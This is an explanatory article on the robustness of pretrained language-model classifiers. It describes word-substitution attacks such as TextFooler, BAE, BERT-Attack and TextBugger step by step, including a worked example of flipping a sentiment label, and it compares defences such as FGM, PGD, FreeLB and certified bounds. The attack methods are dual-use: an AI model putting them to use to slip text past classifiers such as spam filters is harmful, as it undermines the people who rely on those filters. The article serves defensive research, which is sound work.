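# Geometry-aware adversarial training for robustness of pretrained language models

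## How do word-substitution attacks fool a language model?

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" to a film review or "spam" to an email. The standard way to build one is to take a language model already trained on a large body of unlabelled text and train it further on labelled examples. These classifiers score well on ordinary text, but an attacker can often change the label by replacing a few words with near-synonyms. Researchers call the search for such replacements a word-substitution attack and the altered text an adversarial example.

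Adversarial training is the usual defence. The developer finds worst-case inputs and trains the classifier to label them correctly. Finding these inputs takes the most computation. Geometry-aware methods reduce that computation, or direct the search better, by treating words and texts as points in a space. They use the distance between two word vectors, the region a word's synonyms span, or the distance from a text to the surface where the label changes. The attacks they must defend against rely on a few facts about how a language model represents text.

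### Tokens, vectors and the decision boundary

A language model works on tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word splits into several. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) represents a text as a finite sequence of tokens and a classifier as a function from such sequences to probabilities over the labels. Because these inputs are discrete, the vocabulary has no token halfway between "good" and "great", and text cannot change gradually in the way an image can become one per cent brighter.

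A language model's first layer replaces each token with an embedding, or word vector, which is a list of numbers that represents the token. In the base version of BERT, the model that most of this research attacks, the list has 768 entries. A text of 20 tokens becomes 15,360 numbers, so one can treat it as a point in a continuous space with that many dimensions. Swapping one token for another changes only that token's 768 coordinates.

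BERT is an encoder, a network that turns text into vectors. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained it on unlabelled text, using the words on both sides of each position as context. They then fine-tuned it for particular tasks by adding one output layer and training it further on labelled examples. Fine-tuning reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label, which is 0.04 when that probability is 0.96 and 0.82 when it is 0.44. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes that together give the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the model's weights the opposite way. One can also hold the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the embeddings, which gives the direction in which a small shift of the text's vectors raises the loss most.

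*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni et al., 2022) describes a classifier as a set of scoring functions, one per label. The classifier predicts the label with the highest score. The decision boundary between two labels is the surface where their scores are equal; if there are only two labels, each has a probability of 50% there. An attack is then the smallest change that moves an input across the boundary.

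For images, an attacker can compute that move almost directly by shifting every pixel slightly along the gradient of the loss. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) explained in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* why this method does not carry over to text. Words are discrete, so the loss has no gradient with respect to them. It does have a gradient with respect to their embeddings, but replacing every word with a close neighbour produces an odd-looking sentence, and readers notice changed words, unlike changed pixels. Most text attackers therefore search among real words. Some have the model's weights and use gradients to choose the words, but the typical attacker has only black-box access, which means sending texts to the model and reading back the label probabilities.

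Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, gave the definition that later work mostly follows. Write F(X) for the label that the model gives to a text X. An altered text X′ is a valid adversarial example when

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε,

where Sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1 and ε is a threshold that the attacker fixes in advance. The second condition does the delicate work, since without it the attacker could turn "good" into "bad" and count the changed label as a success. In practice Sim is usually the output of a sentence encoder, a separate network that maps a whole sentence to one vector. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two sentences' vectors.

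### TextFooler, step by step

The same paper introduced TextFooler, which remains the reference attack in this literature. It first ranks the words by a score, which it computes by deleting each word in turn, running the classifier on the remaining text, and measuring how far the probability of the correct label falls. If the deletion changes the predicted label, the score also includes the rise in the new label's probability. TextFooler leaves words such as "the" and "when" out of the ranking because replacing them would make the sentence ungrammatical.

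The attack then takes the words in order of importance. For each one, it lists up to 50 nearest neighbours from a table of word vectors, keeping only those with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The attacker supplies this table, which is separate from the classifier's own embeddings. A part-of-speech check removes candidates of the wrong grammatical type, and a sentence encoder removes those that bring the sentence's similarity to the original below the threshold ε. The classifier scores each remaining version. If any version flips the label, the attack stops and returns the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that most lowers the probability of the correct label and moves on to the next word. The procedure is greedy because it never undoes a swap.

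In an invented example with illustrative numbers, a classifier gives the review "A charming film with a clever plot" a 0.96 probability of being positive. Deleting "charming" lowers the probability to 0.71, deleting "clever" lowers it to 0.80, and deleting any other word barely changes it, so the attack starts with "charming". Its neighbours include "charm", which fails the part-of-speech check, and "seductive", which fails the sentence check. "Delightful", "lovely" and "cute" pass both checks and give probabilities of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.78. None flips the label, so the attack uses "cute", which lowers the probability most, and moves on to "clever". The candidates that pass both checks are "smart" (0.74), "ingenious" (0.80), "crafty" (0.44) and "wily" (0.41). Both "crafty" and "wily" flip the label, and the attack returns the sentence with "crafty" because it is closer to the original, even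 though "wily" lowers the probability more.

| Text | Probability of "positive" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A charming film with a clever plot | 0.96 | positive |
| A cute film with a clever plot | 0.78 | positive |
| A cute film with a crafty plot | 0.44 | negative |

The attack ran the classifier 15 times: once on the original, seven times for the deletions and seven times for the surviving candidates.

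Real classifiers fail in much the same way. Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to attack a BERT model on 1,000 IMDB film reviews averaging 215 words, and the model's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%. The attack changed 6.1% of the words, or about 13 in a review of average length, and ran the model 1,134 times per review. It needs the ranking to find the few words that provide most of the classifier's evidence. On a set of much shorter film reviews, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, but when the experimenters picked the same proportion of words at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

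In an attack on an older type of network, human judges gave the original and altered text the same label for 92% of a sample of short film reviews. In one failed substitution, "shows the ransom money" became "testify the ransom money". "Testify" can replace "show" in one sense of the word, but not the sense used here.

### Why antonyms are neighbours

A word-substitution attack needs a reliable list of synonyms, and ordinary word vectors don't provide one. Widely used vectors such as GloVe are trained so that words appearing in similar contexts get similar vectors. Antonyms appear in nearly identical contexts, so they get similar vectors too. For example, a hotel can be described as "expensive" or "inexpensive" without changing the rest of the sentence. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić et al., 2016) reports that "cheaper" and "inexpensive" are among the five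 nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive", and that "west" is the nearest neighbour of "east". An attacker using such a list could reverse the meaning of a review and wrongly count the model's changed prediction as a successful attack.

Their remedy, counter-fitting, takes finished vectors and moves them. It needs a list of known synonym pairs and a list of known antonym pairs, and it measures the distance d between two vectors as one minus their cosine similarity. It then minimises the sum of three penalties:

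- For each antonym pair, max(0, 1 − d). The penalty vanishes once the two vectors stand at right angles or further apart.
- For each synonym pair, d itself, which pulls the two together.
- For each pair of words that were close neighbours at the start, max(0, new d − old d). This keeps most of what the original vectors had captured, because neighbours pay for drifting apart.

If "expensive" and "inexpensive" begin with a cosine similarity of 0.8, their distance is 0.2 and the first penalty is 0.8, so the optimiser pushes them apart strongly. Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, and a full run took under two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". On SimLex-999, a test that compares vector similarity with human similarity judgements, the rank correlation rose from 0.41 to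 0.58 for the GloVe vectors and from 0.69 to 0.74 for a stronger starting set.

TextFooler and several of its rivals take their candidates from these counter-fitted vectors. The list is still imperfect, since it retains "afford" and includes "testify". The second word reflects a limit that counter-fitting does not address, which is that each word has only one vector for all of its senses.

### Candidates from context, and from typing errors

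Two attacks from 2020 replace the fixed table with a masked language model, such as pretrained BERT, which predicts what word fits a given position. The candidates then depend on the sentence. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, illustrate the benefit with "The restaurant service was poor". A table of word vectors may give "broke" as a replacement for "poor", while a model that uses the context gives "terrible".

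BAE hides the target word and uses BERT to fill the gap. It can also open a gap next to a word and insert a new one. Because BERT predicts the hidden word only from its context, it may well suggest "bad" in place of "good" in "the food was good". BAE relies on a sentence encoder and a part-of-speech check to filter out such candidates. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the target word in place while BERT makes its predictions, so the candidates tend to be closer to the original meaning. For sentiment tasks, it also removes antonyms with a dictionary. It hides words only in the ranking step, where TextFooler deletes them. One pass of BERT supplies candidates for every position. When BERT splits a word into pieces, the attack combines the predictions for the pieces and keeps the most fluent combinations.

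On IMDB reviews, BERT-Attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 11.4%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler. It also used fewer than half as many queries (454 against 1,134) and changed fewer words. BAE had more mixed results against BERT. With replacements alone, it reduced an IMDB classifier's accuracy to 46%, while TextFooler reduced it to 32%. With both replacements and insertions, BAE reduced it to 16%. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that candidate words from BERT affect a BERT classifier less because the two models started with the same weights. BAE's texts read better, however. Across three datasets, annotators identified the original sentiment in 84% to 85% of its replacement-only examples, compared with 79% to 83% of TextFooler's.

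*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) edits characters as well as words. It generates five versions of each important word by inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a look-alike character, or choosing a nearby word from a table of word vectors. For "foolish", these are "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" and "silly". The attack keeps whichever version lowers the classifier's confidence most. Misspellings work well against a model with a fixed dictionary of whole words, because the model gives every string outside the dictionary the same "unknown" vector and so loses the information in the word. A spell-checker can undo many of these edits, as Goyal and colleagues note, but not the substitution of a correctly spelled synonym.

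### The size of the search

All of the attacks so far choose substitutes one word at a time because there are too many combinations to try. Suppose each word w has a synonym set S(w). *S-GBT* (2026), a paper on defences with mathematical guarantees, builds this set from the nearest neighbours of w within a fixed distance in embedding space. It then defines the attacker's search space as every text made by keeping each word or replacing it with a member of its set. For W words with T substitutes each, *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) counts (T + 1)^W − 1 altered texts.

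A 20-word sentence with ten options per word, including the original, has 10^20 possible versions. Classifying them all at a million per second would take about three million years. A greedy attack that ranks the words first needs 20 queries for the ranking and at most 180 more to test the nine alternatives at each position, but it may miss a combination of swaps that only works jointly.

Population-based attacks look for such combinations. Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of 60 altered versions of the text. In each round, it favours the versions that move the classifier furthest towards the wrong label and combines pairs of them, taking each word at random from one or the other. It then swaps one more word in each new version for a neighbour in the counter-fitted table, using a language model to remove neighbours that do not fit the context. The attack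 stops after at most 20 rounds. *TextAttack* (2020), a toolkit, keeps these settings in its standard version of the attack. Against an older sentiment classifier, the method succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews, compared with 52% for a greedy version of the same swaps. In one review, changes such as "terrible" to "horrific" and "kids" to "youngsters" moved the classifier's prediction from 78% negative to 60% positive.

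Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, searched for substitutions with a particle swarm. Each of the 60 particles is a complete version of the text, and each word in it has a probability of changing. In each round, a particle moves towards the best version it has found and the best found by any particle, with occasional random mutations. The researchers took substitutes from HowNet, a dictionary that describes words by about 2,000 basic units of meaning. This gave 11 candidates per word on short film reviews, compared with about three from counter-fitted vectors with a language-model filter. With the HowNet candidates, the swarm fooled BERT on 91.2% of those reviews and a greedy search fooled it on 74.8%.

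When a paper changes the search and also widens the choice of words, it is hard to tell how much each contributes to such a gain. Yoo and colleagues varied only the search and held the candidates and filters fixed. The table gives their results for BERT on Yelp reviews with counter-fitted candidates. Beam search, in the second row, is a greedy search that keeps the eight best versions at each step instead of one.

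| Search method | Attacks that succeed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 33.7% | 189 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 5,098 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 |

The swarm search finds more adversarial texts than the ranked greedy search but takes about a hundred times as much computation. The choice of candidate words matters more than the choice of search method. When Yoo and colleagues gave the ranked greedy search HowNet candidates and a looser set of filters, its success rate rose from 33.7% to 91.9%.

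The same caution applies to recent results. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents a new genetic attack that, in its best case, cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE cut it to 27.6%. But the new attack changed nearly twice as many words as BAE and applies no part-of-speech or similarity filter.

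### Four measures

Papers on attacks and defences mostly report the same four numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still labels correctly after the attacker has tried to alter them. The attack success rate is the share of attempted texts that the attacker gets the classifier to mislabel, and attackers normally attempt only texts that the classifier already labels correctly. The query count is the average number of times the attacker runs the model per text.

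Suppose a classifier labels 940 of 1,000 test texts correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94.0%. An attacker then tries to change the classifier's prediction on each of those 940 texts and succeeds on 752, which is an attack success rate of 80.0%. The classifier still labels 188 of the 1,000 texts correctly, so its accuracy under attack is 18.8%. The attacker runs the model 282,000 times in total, so the query count is an average of 300 per attacked text.

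These invented figures are close to real ones. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) ran TextFooler, with limits on how much it could change each text, against an undefended BERT that sorted news stories by topic. Clean accuracy was 94.5%, accuracy under attack was 19.1%, the attack success rate was 79.6% and the query count was 317. A defence can raise the query count even where it barely changes the other figures, and doubling the queries doubles the attacker's work on each text.

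## How does adversarial training on word vectors work, and what does it cost?

Adversarial training needs new inputs that fool the model throughout training, because each weight update changes which inputs do so. TextFooler runs the model hundreds of times to look for one such input, which is too slow to repeat for every text throughout training. Methods that work on word vectors avoid this search over words by adding a perturbation, a vector of small changes, to a text's embeddings and using the gradient of the loss to choose its direction. The perturbed embeddings usually don't match any real sentence, but one gradient calculation is enough to find them.

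### The min-max objective

For images, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem nested inside another. Applied to embeddings, their objective is

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

- X is the text's embeddings, with one row of numbers per token, and y is the correct label.
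- δ is the perturbation, which has the same shape as X. Its length ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and ε is the largest length allowed. The permitted perturbations fill a ball of radius ε around X.
- f_θ is the classifier with weights θ, and L is the loss.
- E is the average over labelled texts, in practice those in the training set.

The inner maximisation, the attack, holds the weights fixed and finds the perturbation in the ball that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation, the training, adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these worst-case losses. With two labels, a loss below 0.69 means the correct label has a probability above 50%. If the worst loss in the ball is below 0.69, no perturbation in the ball can change the prediction.

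This guarantee depends on finding the true maximum, but in a deep network a gradient search finds only a local peak. Mądry and colleagues therefore started searches from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks lay far apart, but their losses were nearly equal. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) reports a smaller check on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, in which 100 random starts again led to almost the same loss. These results suggest that gradient search comes close to the worst case inside the ball, though neither check rules out a rare higher peak.

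### One step and several steps

The fast gradient method, or FGM, treats the loss as a straight slope. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, then for a small perturbation

L(X + δ) ≈ L(X) + g · δ,

where g · δ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. Among all perturbations of a given length, the one that points along g makes this sum largest. The best choice in the ball is therefore

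δ = ε g / ‖g‖,

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖.

Suppose a text has one token, its embedding has two coordinates, the gradient is (1.2, 1.6) and ε is 0.6. The gradient's length is √(1.44 + 2.56) = 2, so its direction is (0.6, 0.8). The FGM perturbation is ε times this direction, or (0.36, 0.48), and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

The prediction gets worse with distance because the slope changes along the way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes shorter steps of length α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

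δ_{t+1} = Π( δ_t + α g_t / ‖g_t‖ ).

Here g_t is the gradient at X + δ_t, and Π is the projection onto the ball. If the new perturbation is no longer than ε, the projection leaves it alone. Otherwise it multiplies the perturbation by ε divided by its length, which pulls it back to the surface of the ball. (The "descent" in the name is on the negative of the loss, so the loss itself goes up.)

In the same example, with α = 0.5 and a start from zero, the first step gives (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5 and lies inside the ball. If the gradient at this new point is (1.5, 0), its direction is (1, 0), and the second step leads to (0.8, 0.4), which has length 0.894. That exceeds 0.6, so the projection multiplies both coordinates by 0.6/0.894 = 0.671 and returns (0.537, 0.268). This perturbation is as long as the FGM one but points in a different direction, because PGD recomputed the gradient after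 the first step and the gradient had changed.

### A method for better accuracy

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied FGM to word embeddings instead of pixels. They used a recurrent network, as was standard before BERT. The network could have made perturbations of length ε negligible by learning very large embeddings, so they normalized the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance.

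FGM was meant to improve accuracy on ordinary text. Its paper says the method was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker who submits text presumably can't reach the embedding layer. On IMDB film reviews, FGM training reduced the error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%. A variant that needs no labels, and so can also learn from unlabelled reviews, reduced it to 5.91%. Random perturbations of the labelled reviews reduced it only to 7.20%, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the gradient and barely changes the loss.

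The training also changed the word vectors. "Bad" fell from third to nineteenth among the nearest neighbours of "good". The sentiment labels thus had part of the effect of counter-fitting, which moves antonyms apart.

The gain in accuracy was surprising because adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on unaltered images. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which training with seven PGD steps lowered that accuracy from 95.0% to 87.3%. Given the gain on text, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues designed FreeLB to improve language understanding rather than security. It raised BERT's overall score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4.

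### How FreeLB reuses gradients

Training handles texts in small groups called batches. For each batch, a forward pass runs the texts through the network to get the loss, and a backward pass computes the gradients from it. The backward pass that gives the gradient for the embeddings can also give the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. Ordinary PGD training uses K passes only to build a perturbation, then one more to update the weights.

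Shafahi and colleagues use the spare gradients to update the weights at every step. Their "free" method repeats each batch m times in a row and divides the number of epochs, or passes through the training set, by m. On a set of small images, training took 785 minutes with m = 8, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD. Robustness was about the same as with PGD. But *Fast is better than free* (2020) notes that the method needed more than 200 epochs and ten hours on these images, while ordinary training can finish in minutes.

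Updating the weights between steps has a drawback, which is that each perturbation targets a model that has since changed. FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", keeps the weights fixed until the end of the batch:

1. Start from a small random perturbation δ_0.
2. Run a forward and a backward pass at the current perturbation. Add 1/K of the weight gradient to a running total, and use the embedding gradient to take a PGD step.
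3. After K such passes, update the weights once with the total.

With K = 3, the update averages the weight gradients at δ_0, δ_1 and δ_2. This is like training on a batch three times larger that contains each text at three levels of difficulty, whereas PGD training uses only the hardest version. The last PGD step produces δ_3, but the model never trains on it.

Dropout switches off random units during training. If the selection changes between steps, each step attacks a slightly different network. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues therefore kept the same units off for all K steps. On one GLUE task, this raised the median score from 69.3 to 71.1. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 67.6.

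They tested robustness only inside the embedding space, by searching for the largest rise in loss near each text. On the same task, the median rise was 0.00014 after FreeLB and 0.00061 after ordinary fine-tuning. They also argued that an adversary who perturbs embeddings is strictly stronger than one who edits text, because word swaps cannot produce most of these perturbations. This is true only if the ball of allowed perturbations, of radius ε, contains the word swaps. Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *SemRoDe* that real substitutions often move a text further than ε, into regions where the model has had no training.

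### FreeLB++ and the size of the search region

Li and colleagues, in their 2021 benchmark of defences, made two changes to FreeLB. Their version, FreeLB++, drops the projection and takes more steps. The perturbation still can't grow without limit, because each step has length α. Starting from zero, the triangle inequality gives

‖δ_t‖ ≤ ‖δ_{t−1}‖ + α ≤ … ≤ tα.

Three steps of 0.1 can move the word vectors at most 0.3 from the original text, and 30 steps can move them at most 3. A random start adds its length to these limits. The number of steps therefore sets the size of the search region. The perturbation reaches the full distance only if every gradient points the same way. In the example above, two steps of 0.5 reached 0.894 rather than 1 before projection.

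Li and colleagues first varied the norm limit ε for BERT models on AGNEWS, a set of news stories sorted by topic. The table gives accuracy under attack, plus clean accuracy for FreeLB.

| Norm limit ε | PGD, TextFooler | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.8% | 30.5% | 43.6% | 95.4% |
| 0.1 | 43.6% | 36.1% | 40.0% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 45.2% | 45.8% | 42.5% | 94.9% |
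| None | 45.2% | 45.8% | 42.5% | 94.9% |

Under TextFooler, raising the limit from 0.01 to 1 more than doubled accuracy for PGD and added 15.3 points for FreeLB. The last two rows are identical, so the perturbations never grew large enough for a limit of 1 to constrain them. Each accuracy under attack comes from 1,000 texts, which implies a sampling error of about 1.6 points. The gains under TextFooler are much larger than that.

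However, the size of the improvement depends on the limit it is measured from. Li and colleagues describe 0.01 as a usual limit and cite the FreeLB paper, but that paper uses 0.01 for only one of the nine GLUE tasks and limits between 0.15 and 0.6 for the other eight. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same range for its FreeLB baseline. Measured from a limit of 0.1, FreeLB gains 9.7 points and PGD only 1.6.

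The improvement also depends on the attack. FreeLB did not improve robustness to BERT-Attack on AGNEWS. On IMDB reviews, however, accuracy under that attack was 21.7% with FreeLB and 39.9% with FreeLB++.

Training with a very small perturbation region can even make a model easier to attack. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on IMDB with three PGD steps and a perturbation limit of 0.003. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 93.5% to 93.8%, but TextFooler's success rate also rose, from 80.6% to 94.7%. Another word-substitution attack became less successful, so the model did not become more vulnerable to every attack. Still, the result fits the method's early history, when small perturbations mainly improved accuracy on ordinary text.

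### Why more steps help, up to a point

Li and colleagues then removed the limit and varied the number of steps. Accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and at 10 for PGD without projection, and fell with more steps. Clean accuracy peaked earlier, at 5 steps for both.

They suggested that the number of steps may matter because adversarial training explores the embedding space around each text. With too few steps, the model may learn to handle only a small region, and a strong attack can get outside it. With too many, the perturbed examples may no longer resemble the original text, so training on them makes the model worse at handling ordinary language.

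Because the step length was fixed, every extra step also enlarged the region, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more steps from that of a larger region. A cleaner test would keep tα constant and compare, say, 30 steps of 0.1 with three steps of 1. Li and colleagues also didn't measure how far the perturbations travelled or whether they came near the vectors of real synonyms. The explanation also doesn't account for why the two methods peak at different step counts.

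Some later evidence suggests that distance matters more than the number of steps. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Liu and He, 2024) compared one-step and multi-step perturbations on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The two had the same sign in over 90% of dimensions, compared with about half expected by chance. If the direction barely changes, extra steps mostly make the perturbation longer, and one long step should do nearly as well. The paper's defence builds on this idea. It takes one step per text, starts in the direction found in the previous epoch, and uses the time saved to train for more epochs. It was more robust than four other defences under several attacks, though the new starting point and the extra epochs may account for part of the improvement.

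The idea that perturbations can go too far also has some support. Formento and colleagues observe that after enough steps, FreeLB++ can move a word's vector close to that of another word that may not be a synonym. The model then learns to predict the same label even though the meaning may have changed. One remedy is to replace the ball with a region built from the vectors of each word's synonyms, such as their convex hull.

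In *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022) proposed that the decline instead occurs because too many steps carry the examples too far across the decision boundary. They based their own method, GAT, on this idea, applying FGM or FreeLB++ to texts that already lie near the boundary. They also repeated the step-count experiment for FreeLB++ on film reviews, using short sentences from SST-2 and longer reviews from IMDB.

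| Steps | SST-2, TextFooler | SST-2, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41.9% | 93.3% | 39.5% | 92.1% |
| 30 | 45.6% | 93.4% | 49.8% | 92.3% |
| 50 | 45.5% | 92.0% | 50.2% | 92.3% |

Here robustness levels off after 30 steps instead of falling. Clean accuracy drops only on SST-2, by 1.4 points on a test set of 872 sentences, which is weak evidence of harm. The evidence that going from 10 to 30 steps helps is stronger than the evidence that going further hurts.

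### The price of a search step

Each search step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, and these passes take up most of the training time. The table shows the number of passes. Its last column is based on ten epochs on the 25,000 IMDB training reviews in batches of 24, the settings that Zhu, Gu and colleagues used.

| Training method | Forward-backward passes per batch | Passes for ten epochs on IMDB |
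|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 10,420 |
| FGM | 2 | 20,840 |
| FreeLB, 3 steps | 3 | 31,260 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 114,620 |
| FreeLB++, 30 steps | 30 | 312,600 |

FGM needs one pass to find the perturbation and one to train on it. PGD with K steps needs K passes to find the perturbation and one to train on it. FreeLB and FreeLB++ need only K passes in total because they collect the weight gradients during the search. The "free" in their names refers to these gradients, since the search still takes more compute with every step.

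Measured training time grows more slowly than the number of passes. Altinisik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on IMDB for four epochs in 79 minutes. Three-step PGD took 158 minutes, twice as long, although it needs at least four times as many passes. This may be partly because a pass made only to find a perturbation can skip the weight gradients. Training still takes substantial time with larger models or more steps. Yang and colleagues report about two hours per IMDB epoch for PGD training of BERT on a single graphics card.

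Training on real word swaps takes longer than training with a short search on embeddings. In the same comparison by Altinisik and colleagues, a method that searches for adversarial words during training took 1,600 minutes (about 27 hours), ten times as long as three-step PGD. But a long search on embeddings loses much of this advantage. Thirty steps would take about 15 hours if each step takes as long as it did in the three-step run, or about 40 hours if time rises in proportion to the number of passes.

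Even a few steps take too long for some developers. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a competition entry on logical reasoning, used FreeLB with the base version of its model. It dropped FreeLB for the large version because a penalty on inconsistent predictions had given the same score without multiplying the training time.

Additional steps also bring smaller gains. On IMDB, increasing FreeLB++ from 10 to 30 steps raised accuracy under TextFooler by 10.3 points, but increasing it from 30 to 50 raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. Each increase added 20 passes per batch.

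## What region around a word should training defend?

A ball around a word's vector can exclude some of the word's synonyms and include unrelated words, because it doesn't depend on where the synonyms lie.

In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) say that a better region should contain every allowed substitute and as little else as possible. It should also be continuous and convex, so that a gradient search can move through it freely. The convex hull of the synonyms meets these conditions because it is the smallest convex region that contains them all. Whether training on the hull produces a more robust classifier has to be tested by experiment, and the answer depends largely on whose list of synonyms the defender uses.

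### A ball with preferred directions

An early alternative to FGM kept the limit on length and restricted the directions. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, built the perturbation from directions that lead to real words. If a word has vector v and its k-th neighbour has vector v_k, the direction between them is

d_k = (v_k − v) / ‖v_k − v‖.

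The perturbation is a weighted sum of these directions, one for each of the word's ten nearest neighbours. One gradient calculation sets the weights in proportion to how fast the loss rises along each direction, and a limit ε caps their overall size.

The method achieved its aim of making perturbations readable. In one positive review, its strongest perturbation moved "better" towards "worse", while FGM's moved the end-of-text marker towards "Analyze". The restriction had little effect on accuracy on ordinary text. On IMDB, the method's error rate was 6.08%, against 6.12% for FGM, a difference of ten reviews in a test set of 25,000.

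The method is flawed as a defence because a word's close neighbours often include its antonyms, as with "better" and "worse". Training on these directions can therefore require the model to keep the label "positive" as the meaning reverses. The directions also all have length one, so the same limit applies whether a neighbour is near or far, and a negative weight moves the vector away from the neighbour. Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, refined the idea by discarding small perturbations so that only a few words in each text change, but their region still depends on directions towards nearby words rather than on where the synonyms are.

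### Boxes, hulls and spare volume

Two other shapes use the vectors of the word and its synonyms. An axis-aligned box lets each coordinate vary independently between the smallest and largest values found among those vectors. The convex hull allows only weighted averages of the vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to one.

The difference in volume between the box and the hull grows quickly with the number of synonyms. If the word is at the origin and each of its d synonyms lies at distance 1 along its own axis, the box is a cube of volume 1. The hull is the corner of that cube where the coordinates add up to at most 1. With two synonyms it is a triangle of area 1/2, and with three it is a pyramid on that triangle, with volume 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Adding the dth synonym divides the volume by d, so the hull's volume is 1/d!.

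The table adds the smallest ball that is centred on the word and contains all the synonyms.

| Synonyms | Hull | Box | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.14 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 1 | 4.19 |
| 8 | 0.000025 | 1 | 4.06 |

With eight synonyms, the box is 40,320 times as large as the hull. These factors multiply across the words of a text.

How much a classifier's score can change within the region matters more than the region's volume. Suppose the score is the sum of the coordinates. It can rise by at most 1 within the hull, which is the rise a real synonym causes, but by d within the box, at the corner where every coordinate equals 1. With d = 8, training over the box therefore defends this classifier against a change eight times as large as any of the eight synonyms could cause.

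Including space that contains no words in the defended region harms training. Adversarial training searches the region for the point where the model's loss is highest. If that point is in the empty space, the model uses capacity to defend against an input that no attacker can submit. The empty space may also lie near words with other meanings, which the model then has to give the same label.

Giving all linked synonyms a single vector takes the same mistake to an extreme. A classifier would then be perfectly robust to swaps among them, because it could not tell them apart. But *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) found that chains of neighbours joined 19,122 of 50,000 words into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". When Dong and colleagues tried grouping on IMDB, accuracy was 71.3% both with and without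 an attack.

### What a box can prove

The box's one large advantage is that bounds on it are easy to compute. Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation, a method from image classification that passes a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value.

Take an invented word with vector (0.2, 0.5) and synonyms at (0.4, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.6). The box runs from 0.1 to 0.4 in the first coordinate and from 0.3 to 0.6 in the second. For a unit with weights a and bias b, and a box with lower ends l and upper ends u, the output lies within

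a · (l + u)/2 + b ± |a| · (u − l)/2,

where |a| replaces each weight by its absolute value. If the unit just adds the two coordinates, this gives 0.7 ± 0.3, or a range from 0.4 to 1.0. Yet all three words produce exactly 0.7. The box has lost the fact that one coordinate falls whenever the other rises. The next layer then starts from the wider range and usually adds slack of its own.

At the output, the method compares a lower bound on the correct label's score with an upper bound on the score of every other label. If the correct label's lower bound is higher than all the upper bounds, no combination of allowed swaps can change the prediction. This proof, usually called a certificate, covers about 10^31 altered texts for a typical IMDB review. If the method can't produce a certificate, the model may still be robust, because the bounds may be too loose to show it.

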